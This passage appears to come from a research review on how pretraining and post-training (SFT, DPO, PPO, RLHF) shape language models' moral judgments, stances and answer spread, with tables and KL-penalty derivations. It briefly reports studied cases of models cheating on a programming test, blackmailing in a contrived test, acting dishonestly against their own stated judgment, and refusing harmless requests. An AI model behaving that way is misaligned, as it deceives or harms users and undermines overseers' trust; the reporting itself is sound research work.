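The Llama assistants were also more consistent across layers than their base models. Moral posts should score above the baseline along the direction, but in the 8B base model they scored below it in 33% of layers, compared with 4% in the 8B assistant. For the 70B model, the figures were 25% in the base model and 3% in the assistant.

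The researchers tested whether the directions affect answers by adding each one to the models' hidden states while the models filled in a questionnaire on moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting the direction shifted them the other way. This happened in both base models and assistants, though the answers shifted less in the Qwen assistants than in their base models, and more in the Llama 8B and Mistral assistants than in theirs.

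Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires moral structure acquired in pretraining rather than introducing it. Their data support the claim that the structure forms before post-training, but the changes post-training makes can be large. The rise of 0.35 for care in Llama 8B is as large as many of the separations in the base models.

### Moral content, general judgment or the word "morally"

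A direction for care may track the topics that come up in posts about care, such as children and illness. It may also track a broader sense of good and bad. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found this kind of mixing in several assistants. When asked to rate the grammar of sentences from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". Across 68 sentences, its ratings for grammar and morality had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people. Suppressing the moral direction inside the models corrected this mixing.

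Liga and colleagues point out that a prompt like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A model component that affects the answer might respond to any of these, so Liga and colleagues designed their study to separate the possibilities.

They therefore wrote pairs of phrases in which the better and the worse version differ by one to three tokens. Some pairs involve a moral standard, such as comforting or mocking a child. Others involve prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host when arriving at a party. The rest describe things that are simply good or bad, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 whose ratings matched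 the intended category. They gave the models each pair both with and without the word "morally".

The study focuses on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers first used a separate set of moral prompts to pick the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality. To measure a head's influence, they ran the model on the worse phrase but replaced that head's output with its output from the run on the better phrase. If the model's verdict then became more favourable, the head carried part of the difference between the two phrases.

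Nearly every head had a larger effect on moral prompts than on the original controls, so comparing the sizes of these effects directly would have been misleading. Liga and colleagues instead calculated each head's share of the summed effect of all heads on the same pair. If the ten chosen heads were specific to morality, their combined share should have been larger on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence or manners.

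The heads did not come close to strongly favoring moral pairs over other normative pairs in any single model. The share on moral pairs divided by the share on the other normative pairs was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. The heads still affect moral verdicts. Disabling them removed about a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, it removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, while disabling ten randomly chosen heads removed 1 to 3%.

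These heads also matter for pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person through nobody's conduct, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt left out the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on the normative ones. They seem to belong to a general mechanism for evaluation, which the models apply to theft, rudeness and bad luck alike.

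The team also examined features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program extracts from hidden states, and found that the word "morally" mattered most. Features that had seemed to mark moral prompts responded nearly as strongly to the harvest phrase followed by "is morally" as to a moral phrase, and barely responded to moral prompts without the word. A researcher who had compared only moral prompts containing "morally" with neutral prompts lacking it would have wrongly concluded that these features represented a moral concept. However, the features captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so this result may reflect the extraction method more than the models.

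The models still have information about which standard applies. When asked to complete a phrase with "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the human raters' chosen standard in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Removing the direction for moral words from the hidden state weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested, and affected other pairs less or not at all. So Yu and colleagues can be right that base models represent distinct moral concerns, even though the models reach verdicts mostly through mechanisms that they use for many kinds of judgment.

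### How the heads change after post-training

Liga and colleagues also compared each base model with its assistant by correlating the heads' average shares of the effect on moral pairs. The correlation ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 on the original moral prompts. On the new pairs, it was 0.78 in Qwen2.5 7B and at least 0.88 in the other six model pairs. The heads with the largest shares before post-training therefore mostly had the largest shares afterwards, but the base model's top head remained among the assistant's top ten in only four of the seven model pairs.

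The absolute size of the effects changed much more. The table shows the change in the total across all heads on the original moral prompts.

| Model | Change from base model to assistant |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −48% |
| Gemma 2B | −13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +20% |

The effects fell in all four of the smallest models, in some by nearly half. In the three larger models, the changes were smaller and went in both directions. The falls don't show a loss of moral sense, because the effects are changes in the probability of the approving and disapproving words, and they shrink if an assistant gives all those words less probability.

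The assistants received the same plain text as the base models, without a chat template. This makes the comparison within each pair fair, but it shows how an assistant completes a sentence, not how it answers a user. Post-training could barely change how a model evaluates plain text and still add something that takes effect only in conversation.

### Representing a wrong and refraining from it

A base model can represent theft as wrong without being reluctant to endorse it, because it needs moral distinctions to predict text both by writers who condemn wrongdoing and by writers who commit it. A better grasp of wrongdoing would make its continuation of a blackmailer's letter more menacing, since continuing the letter convincingly requires representing which secrets would shame the victim and why a decent person would not threaten to reveal them.

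In the OPT experiments, Simmons paired every scenario with both verdicts, so the same model had to justify calling an act moral in one prompt and immoral in another, whatever most people thought of it. The prompt supplied the political identity and the verdict, and the model produced moral language to suit them. The study measured only vocabulary, so it doesn't show how well the models argued for either side. The prompted viewpoint can also influence choices. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models prompted to put avoiding harm first donated 39% less in a giving task than models prompted to put loyalty first.

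A representation of wrongness restrains a model only if it influences the model's output. Schramowski and colleagues built such a connection by hand. GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, often continued toxic openings with more toxic text. The researchers used BERT's moral score to rate each candidate for the next word, and removed most of those that made the passage score badly. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 71% of the toxic openings without this filter and for 31% with it. BERT already contained the moral information before the researchers built the filter, but that information affected GPT-2's output only through the filter.

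Within a single model, the heads that matter for describing an act as good or bad may matter less for choosing between acts. When Liga and colleagues presented the two phrases of a pair as options A and B, the models usually chose the better one. Disabling the ten evaluation heads hurt this choice more than disabling any of the random sets did, but only in about half of the models.

The clearest evidence of a gap between judgment and action comes from assistants. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested several of them on 248 scenarios in which breaking a norm brings some advantage. Two other models, one Claude and one GPT, each wrote half of the scenarios. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average wait in the emergency room. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including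 hers. The tested model first judges which option from a list Dana should choose. In a separate conversation, it is told that it is Dana and chooses from the same list. The assistant version of OLMo 3 7B judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when told it was Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, this model took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. It did so less often when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure from the scenario. Part of the gap between judgment and action may arise because the model explained its judgment before answering but had to act by giving a single letter. When it could reason about the stakes before acting, its choices moved closer to its judgments. In that reasoning, though, it favoured written rules even when following them harmed someone who was not present.

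The study also compared two assistants trained from the same base model, Llama 3.1. The test detected the gap in Meta's own assistant but not in Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Both started with whatever moral distinctions Llama 3.1 had learned from text, so the difference in how far they acted on their judgments must have come from post-training.

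## Which training stage changes moral answers

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can't show which stage of post-training changed an answer. To find out, researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and ask each one the same questions. The most detailed study of this kind found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ordinary chat data changed models' positions early and sometimes by a lot, while preference optimization on popular datasets usually changed them less. Its appendix shows that preference optimization can overturn a position when the preferred and rejected replies express different positions.

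### Scoring a model's stance during training

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They took their questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. They removed the many prompts that asked only for facts, had GPT-4o turn the rest into well-formed questions, and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change, the death penalty and religion. One of the 550 questions is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

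At each checkpoint, the model wrote five replies to every question. GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers used the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the three labels, so a reply could count as 80% supportive and 20% neutral. They averaged these probabilities over all the replies on a topic to get the shares that were supportive, opposed and neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 replies.

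The study describes change with two numbers. Drift magnitude is a stance's share at the end of a training stage minus its share at the start:

drift magnitude = share at end − share at start

If 40% of replies on immigration are neutral before SFT and 70% afterwards, the drift magnitude for the neutral stance is +0.30. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the stance's share of replies comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. If a stage has 6,000 steps and the neutral share gets that close to its peak at step 600, the drift time is 0.1. A low drift time is informative only when the magnitude is large, because a share that hardly moves is near its extreme from the start.

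A stance on a policy is only a rough proxy for a moral judgment, because the stance score doesn't measure people's reasons. Two people may both oppose the death penalty, one because she thinks killing prisoners is wrong and the other because he thinks it fails to deter murder. Someone may also oppose more immigration on purely economic grounds.

The researchers also told GPT-4o to label a reply neutral if it took neither side or avoided expressing a stance, so an even-handed essay and a flat refusal got the same score. An off-topic reply from a base model would presumably count as neutral too. The researchers added "Response:" after each question to encourage base models to answer, but the study doesn't report how often the models did. The starting point of each curve is therefore less certain than the later points.

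### Two sets of demonstrations

The researchers trained each base model separately on two public SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and chatbots, and its English portion supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model wrote Alpaca's instructions and responses, starting from 175 examples written by people. Both datasets were created to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views.

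The two datasets still had different effects on the same base model. SFT on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral replies on immigration by 0.38. SFT on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the share of supportive replies by 0.15. The pattern was the same for the other models and topics, with more neutral replies after WildChat and more supportive ones after Alpaca.

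The change also came early. The Llama model's neutral share on WildChat came close to its peak by about the first checkpoint, 500 steps into a training run of roughly 6,000 (a drift time of 0.09).

Bhatia and colleagues checked whether the models had picked up these stances from the data by retrieving the training examples closest in meaning to their 550 questions and classifying those too. The retrieved examples were 72.3% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca. In a closer look at 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, the team found that 62% were refusals of some kind and 38% gave a balanced discussion. Much of the neutrality that a model learns from WildChat is therefore probably a habit of saying that it has no opinion on a topic such as abortion, rather than of weighing both sides.

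AI assistants wrote the replies in both datasets. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues attribute the dataset's neutrality to that model's tendency to refuse. Alpaca's came from text-davinci-003, which had already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A base model that imitates such replies can pick up the effects of another model's preference training without having any itself. SFT was the stage that changed the Llama model's answers, but some of the reticence or agreeableness the model learned may have come from OpenAI's earlier preference training.

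### Why ordinary preference data changes less

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on about 61,000 pairs of replies from each of two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and compared three training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, uses a reward model and penalizes the assistant for drifting from its SFT version. DPO has no reward model but still compares the assistant with its SFT version. SimPO uses neither a reward model nor that comparison. It trains the model until the preferred reply is more probable per token than the rejected one by a set margin.

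The paper reports "minimal to no" drift from all three, but its figures for UltraFeedback are more mixed. The table gives the change in the supportive share, with the change in the neutral share in brackets.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 (−0.05) | +0.07 (−0.13) | +0.11 (−0.10) |
| Immigration | +0.11 (−0.10) | +0.02 (−0.12) | +0.18 (−0.17) |
| Climate change | +0.20 (−0.18) | +0.01 (−0.10) | +0.27 (−0.24) |

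Most of these changes are much smaller than the rise of 0.38 from SFT on WildChat. But SimPO had a larger effect on answers about climate change than Alpaca had on answers about immigration, and the paper treats the Alpaca result as a clear case of SFT shaping a model's values. The share of neutral replies also fell in all nine cases. PPO and SimPO shifted almost all of these replies towards support, while DPO shifted many of them towards opposition. Even ordinary preference data seems to make a model that tends to stay neutral take sides somewhat more often.

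Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small size of most changes to what they call a low value gap, meaning that the two replies in a typical pair take much the same position and differ in style, length or tone. If both replies to a question about abortion decline to take a side, but one is clear and the other rambles, training on this pair teaches the model to write clearly but not to change its position. The researchers classified the stance of both replies in each pair and found that, in both datasets, the stances in most pairs differed very little.

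The strength of the training differed too. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes a model's weights, was 40 times higher in SFT than in PPO and SimPO, and twice as high as in DPO. WildChat also supplied about four times as many examples as either preference dataset. The researchers took these settings from common practice, so their result is a fair guide to what developers can expect from similar training setups, but it doesn't show that SFT is inherently better at changing a model's positions.

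### Preference pairs that disagree

If preference training changes little because the paired replies agree, it should change more when they disagree. To test this, the team collected 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had a larger Qwen assistant write two replies to each, one supporting a position such as abortion rights or the death penalty and one opposing it. They always marked the supporting reply as preferred in one set of training runs and the opposing reply as preferred in the other.

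The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the share of the stance preferred in training. The averages in the last row are calculated from the paper's full results.

| Topic | PPO, support preferred | PPO, opposition preferred | DPO, support preferred | DPO, opposition preferred | SimPO, support preferred | SimPO, opposition preferred |
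|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Climate change | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.30 | +0.81 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Average of 11 topics | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.17 | +0.01 |

DPO had by far the largest effect. Training the model to prefer opposition to abortion raised the share of opposing replies by 0.90 and lowered the neutral share by 0.85, so the model must have gone from overwhelmingly neutral after SFT to opposing abortion in nearly all its replies. Preference training can therefore almost completely remove a position set by SFT.

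The paper's main text describes DPO's effect differently, saying that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours but moves the model only partway towards a stance it does not favour. Its example is immigration, where it reports that training towards opposition changed the supportive share by 0.46. The appendix shows that 0.46 is the change in the opposing share, and that the supportive share fell by 0.06. The other topics don't fit the description either, because on average DPO moved this Llama model slightly further towards opposition than towards support. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fits it better, with average changes of 0.44 towards support and 0.23 towards opposition.

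In the table, PPO seems to change the model's positions far less, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model. But in the appendix's runs that started from SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised the opposing share by an average of 0.36 when opposition was preferred, compared with 0.27 for DPO. These figures need checking, because the appendix prints identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models, which must be a copying error in at least one case. If they are right for either model, PPO can overturn a position too. The two sets of runs may differ because PPO learns from replies the model writes itself, and a model that nearly always declines to take sides writes few opposing replies for PPO to reward.

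Another weakness of the comparison between methods is that DPO used a learning rate 20 times higher than PPO and SimPO did, so some of its apparent strength may come from that setting. The researchers varied each method's own main parameter but don't report varying the learning rate. They explain SimPO's small changes by saying that training stops changing the model once the margin is reached. This is plausible, but changing the size of the margin made little difference to the results, and a low learning rate would also explain the small changes.

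Anyone who wants to use DPO without altering a model's positions should also be careful with the paper's advice on β, the parameter that sets how closely DPO keeps the model to its SFT version. DPO's formula implies that larger values keep the model closer, but the paper says smaller values do. The formula multiplies the model's departure from its SFT version by β, so with a larger β a smaller departure is enough to satisfy the training objective. The paper itself describes larger values as keeping the model closer in PPO, where β multiplies the penalty directly.

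The stance labels are unreliable for at least one topic. When the researchers used DPO to train the Llama model to prefer replies opposing racism, the share of its replies judged to support racism rose by 0.18, more than the share judged to oppose it did. The Qwen model showed the same pattern. Training on anti-racist replies is unlikely to have made both models more racist. GPT-4o, which assigned the stance labels, may have counted support for racial equality as support for "the topic", which the researchers had labelled "racism".

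### Reasons and choices after DPO

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing moral judgment. It has models choose which of two groups to save in 640 dilemmas written in the style of the Moral Machine. Each group contains one to five people, and the groups vary in age, gender, social status and fitness. The model explains its reasoning before it chooses.

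Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labels the reasons in each explanation using a list of 16. The researchers class eight as consequentialist, meaning they appeal to results, such as saving the most lives or the people with the most years left. They class the other eight as deontological, meaning they appeal to rules, duties or rights, such as treating everyone equally, obeying the law or protecting the vulnerable. The first measure, CDGAP, is the proportion of reasons that are consequentialist minus the proportion that are deontological. It ranges from −1, when all are deontological, to +1, when all are consequentialist. An explanation that cites the number of lives, equal treatment and the law scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33.

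The second measure, UTILITY, uses only dilemmas with groups of different sizes. It divides the extra lives the model saved by the extra lives it could have saved. Choosing two people over one saves one extra life and choosing five over one saves four, so a model given ten dilemmas of each kind could save up to 50 extra lives. If it always chose the five but chose the two only half the time, it would save 45 and score 0.9. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5.

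Samway and colleagues applied both measures to four models after SFT and again after DPO. After DPO, the reasons stated by the three larger models became more deontological. CDGAP fell from 0.04 to −0.10 in OLMo 2 13B, from 0.26 to 0.15 in OLMo 2 32B, and from −0.07 to −0.12 in Tulu 3 70B. It rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the smallest model, AMD's Instella 3B. UTILITY rose in all four models, including from 0.59 to 0.65 in OLMo 2 13B, from 0.80 to 0.88 in Tulu 3 70B, and from 0.50 to 0.62 in Instella.

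Models can talk more about rules while making choices that save more lives, partly because the two measures cover different sets of dilemmas. CDGAP includes dilemmas with groups of equal size, where the number of lives can't settle the choice and every model tested gave more deontological reasons. The classification of reasons also matters, because appeals to equal treatment count as deontological, yet the models in the study that made them more often also tended to save the larger group more often. For example, a model that reasons "every life has equal value, so I should save the five" uses a deontological principle to justify the choice a consequentialist would make.

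Samway and colleagues suggest that preference datasets may favour saving larger groups. Some of the increase could instead reflect greater competence. Instella scored exactly at chance after SFT, so DPO may have helped it read the scenario or compare the two groups. The study has no base checkpoints either, so it shows how DPO changed these models but not how SFT had changed them, or whether DPO was moving them back towards the base model.

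Whether a model gave its decision or its reasons first affected the stated reasons more than DPO did. When the researchers asked for the decision first, the average CDGAP across the models they compared was 0.23, against 0.05 when the reasons came first. The average UTILITY fell from 0.79 to 0.64. DPO shifted CDGAP by at most 0.15 in any of the four models. A comparison of training stages therefore has to keep the order fixed.

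The study also compared six reasoning models, which deliberate at length before answering, with their closest ordinary counterparts. All six saved more lives, and five gave more consequentialist reasons. Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning may be responsible, but the pairs don't isolate its effect well. Two pairs each compare a single Qwen3 model with deliberation switched on and off, so the training is the same. In two others, the reasoning model is distilled, meaning that it learned by imitating the output of DeepSeek R1. In the remaining two pairs, QwQ 32B's reasons were more consequentialist than Qwen2.5 32B's by 0.27, but DeepSeek R1's were slightly less consequentialist than DeepSeek V3's.

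### Gemini with supervised fine-tuning alone

The models in these experiments are small by current standards or use public training data. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues tested much larger commercial models. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the SFT part of Google's post-training, then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

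Some tests gave Gemini dilemmas about how an AI should behave, and another model judged whether it had made the wrong decision. Others measured how often Gemini gave unsafe answers to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful. In a programming test, Gemini had to make an algorithm run faster, and the researchers counted how often it cheated. They also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and had automatic raters look for various behaviours in the replies, though they warn that many of these detections are probably wrong.

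On most of these tests, the SFT-only models behaved very similarly to the released ones, which the researchers hadn't expected. They conclude that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, but caution that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that SFT causes most of the change under ordinary recipes, and extends that finding from stances on immigration to behaviour closer to restraint. But the comparison starts after SFT, so it would give the same result if the pretrained Gemini already refused many of the harmful requests. Similar behaviour before and after reinforcement learning also doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't change it, since Google may have used few rewards relevant to these tests.

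SFT may also teach a model things that nobody could find by reading the demonstrations. Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly, although Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest it as a simple remedy. The post examines three traits that SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. A developer who counts the stances in an SFT dataset may predict a model's opinions on abortion fairly well but fail to predict its behaviour in a situation that none of the examples describes.

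### An older comparison from OpenAI

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave 60 scenarios from the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues to two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and to 30 people. Some had no moral content, some were impersonal dilemmas like the trolley problem, where the harm is indirect, and the rest were personal ones like the footbridge dilemma. Each model answered every scenario 30 times at temperature 0.7.

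Neither text-davinci-002 nor text-davinci-003 is a base model. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by SFT on human demonstrations and highly scored model outputs. It trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, so only text-davinci-003 is an RLHF model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects its writer's earlier claim that RLHF caused text-davinci-002's behaviour, after OpenAI's description of its models showed that text-davinci-002 had not been trained that way. Garcia and colleagues shorten text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002", but OpenAI's *davinci-002* is a separate model, which is a base model.

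People and both models endorsed the sacrifice more readily in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones. The researchers measured the contrast with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. It was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for text-davinci-003. In personal dilemmas, text-davinci-003 was less willing than people to endorse the sacrifice. On this evidence, text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, was more reluctant than text-davinci-002 to harm someone directly for a better result.

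The d of 12.11 for text-davinci-003 is so large mainly because the model gave nearly the same answers every time. Two endorsement rates can differ by at most 1, so the spread between this model's runs must have been below 0.09. The statistic treats variation among 30 runs of one model as if it were the same as variation among 30 people, so the figure does not mean that the model distinguished the two kinds of dilemma 17 times as strongly as people did.

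The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of PPO, because text-davinci-003 was not simply text-davinci-002 with one more stage of training, and the two may have learned from different data. Garcia and colleagues had no need to separate the stages, since they were mainly studying whether people could recognise a model's moral arguments and how far people agreed with them.

### Which data make a stage matter

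In the stance experiments, a training stage changed a model's answers when its examples consistently favoured one kind of answer over another. SFT can readily do this because it usually comes first and every demonstration on a contested subject has to support a position, oppose it or avoid taking one. Even a dataset of recipes, emails and homework help will contain a few such demonstrations, and they tend to lean the same way if a single assistant wrote them all. In preference training, a model learns only from the difference between the two replies in a pair, so it learns nothing about which position to take when both avoid the question. But 9,453 prompts with opposing replies were enough for DPO to shift a neutral model's answers against abortion.

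The small effect of preference training on policy questions may not carry over to requests for help with wrongdoing. Suppose a user asks how to take money from an elderly neighbour's purse, and one reply gives instructions while the other refuses. Most pairs of replies about immigration do not differ in this way. HH-RLHF includes safety-sensitive prompts, and its raters judged replies for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Training on pairs like the purse example could make a model much more likely to refuse without changing its stance on any of the 11 topics, so a test based on those topics would show almost no drift.

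The Gemini results are evidence against a large effect of this kind in one family of models, at least once SFT has trained the model to refuse. For the two OLMo models, Tulu 3 and Instella, the evidence covers only choices between groups of people in a car accident. To learn when a model's reluctance to help a thief first appears, researchers would have to test the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the finished assistant on requests like the one about the purse, using the same format for all three.

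## Why preference training narrows the spread of moral answers

Preference optimization can make a model's answers far more one-sided than the opinions of the judges whose preferences it was trained on. If 60 of 100 judges favour a verdict, the assistant may give that verdict nearly every time. Careless judges and inaccurate reward models can make this worse, but the effect would remain without them because it follows from the training objective.

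### How reward changes the odds of an answer

RLHF maximizes the average reward of the model's answers minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT version. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ from the reference model's. A smaller β lets training move the model further from the reference to increase the reward. For simplicity, the examples below use the base model as the reference.

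Suppose a question has two possible answers, "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The base model says "acceptable" with probability q, the trained model says it with probability p, and that answer earns a higher reward than its rival by an amount a. Apart from a constant, the objective is:

p × a − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Raising p slightly gains reward at the rate a. It also adds to the penalty at the rate β × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))], which is zero when p equals q and grows as p rises. The objective is highest where the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

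p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp(a/β)

Each side of this equation contains odds, meaning the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. The reward therefore multiplies the base model's odds by a fixed factor, exp(a/β). With any number of answers, the rule becomes:

new probability = base probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive this rule and interpret it as updating beliefs, with the base model as the starting opinion and the reward as new evidence. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a model's score falls short of the best possible score by exactly β times the model's KL divergence from the new probabilities. Any algorithm that fully maximizes the objective must therefore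 produce these probabilities. The rule also applies to DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues derived from it.

### A contested dilemma and a near-consensus

If the reward advantage is 1 and β is 0.5, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.39. The table shows its effect on a dilemma that divides people and on a question where nearly everyone agrees. Each pair of percentages gives the more popular answer first.

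| | Contested dilemma | Near-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 / 40 | 95 / 5 |
| Base model | 60 / 40 | 70 / 30 |
| Base model's odds | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| Odds after training | 11.1 | 17.2 |
| Trained model | 92 / 8 | 94.5 / 5.5 |
| Distance from people before training | 0 points | 25 points |
| Distance from people after training | 32 points | 0.5 points |

The same training removes a perfect distributional match on one question and produces a nearly perfect one on the other. The model favours the more popular answer to both questions before and after training, so the majority match doesn't change, and a researcher who checked only that would miss the effect.

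With different numbers, the match in the consensus case could be less close, but the contrast between the cases would remain. If β falls to 0.1, the trained model gives the popular answer more than 99.9% of the time in both cases, which puts it about 40 points from people on the contested dilemma and 5 points on the consensus one. A model that always gives the majority answer differs from people by the share who chose the minority answer, so complete narrowing brings a model closer to people only if the base model differed from them by more than that.

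These examples assume that the reward favours the answer most people give. If it favours an unpopular answer, training can widen the spread before narrowing it. For example, a base model that gives the answer "acceptable" 20% of the time would give it 65% of the time if the same training favoured that answer.

### Counting the same opinion twice

The reward advantage, a, comes from judges' choices. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of a judge preferring one answer over the other are exp(a). An advantage of 1 means that 73% of judges prefer that answer. If 60% prefer it, the advantage is 0.41, and if 95% do, it is 2.94.

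*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a reward model that captures these shares perfectly generally doesn't produce an assistant with the same shares. When β is 1, the rule multiplies the base model's odds by the judges' odds. In the contested dilemma both are 1.5, so the trained model's odds are 2.25 and it gives the popular answer 69% of the time. The base model had already learned from text that people divide 60 to 40, and training on the judges' identical division shifts it further towards the majority.

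A lower β strengthens the effect. The next table shows how often the trained model gives the popular answer when the reward reflects people's preferences exactly.

| β | Contested dilemma (people 60%, base model 60%) | Near-consensus (people 95%, base model 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 81% |
| 1 | 69% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 99% | over 99.9% |

No value of β in the table suits both questions. A high value almost preserves the spread on the contested dilemma, but on the other question, where people nearly agree, it leaves the model's answers much more divided than people's.

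The reward model can learn how judges are split only if the preference data show the split. If one judge labels every pair and always prefers the same verdict, the data contain a preference of 100 to 0, even if half the public would disagree. No finite reward advantage fits such data perfectly, so only β and the length of training limit how one-sided the model becomes. A developer who replaces many human judges with one language model runs this risk on every contested question.

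### Whether the penalty causes or prevents collapse

Researchers disagree about the role of the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues see it as the remedy for narrowing. Without it, a model maximizes reward by putting all its probability on the highest-reward answer, however small that answer's lead. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues describe the same result when judges split 51 to 49, with the model ignoring the minority view entirely. But they attribute the remaining bias to the penalty, because it ties the trained model to a reference model not fitted to human preferences.

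The penalty for moving away from the reference model stops the trained model from putting all its probability on one answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, at the optimum, every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some. But the penalty also keeps the trained model close to the reference model, whose answers may be distributed very differently from people's. If judges split evenly between two answers, both earn the same reward, so if the reference model splits 99 to 1, the trained model does too. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version of this "preference collapse", in which the model disregards a minority view almost completely.

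They looked for such extreme starting points in Llama 2 7B. For each prompt, they generated two replies and calculated how the reference model would divide its probability between them. The split was usually close to 100 to 0, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They are not sure why, but suggest length may be responsible, since a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the reply grows. This result applies to pairs of individual replies, but many different replies can express the verdict "acceptable", and their combined probability may be much closer to even.

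GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the training objective is highest when the model strongly favours one answer. At a β of 0.001, their example of a low value, a reward advantage of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which turns a 60–40 split into more than 99.99% for the favoured answer. Noise in the reward model could easily produce such an advantage.

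GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is consistent with the finding that standard preference data, in which both replies usually take much the same position, changes models' positions relatively little.

Judges who care only about style can still shift the verdicts. Suppose they reward a calm tone regardless of the verdict, and 80% of the base model's "acceptable" replies are calm but only 50% of its "unacceptable" ones are. If the reward for calm replies is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, a 60–40 split in favor of "acceptable" becomes 69–31.

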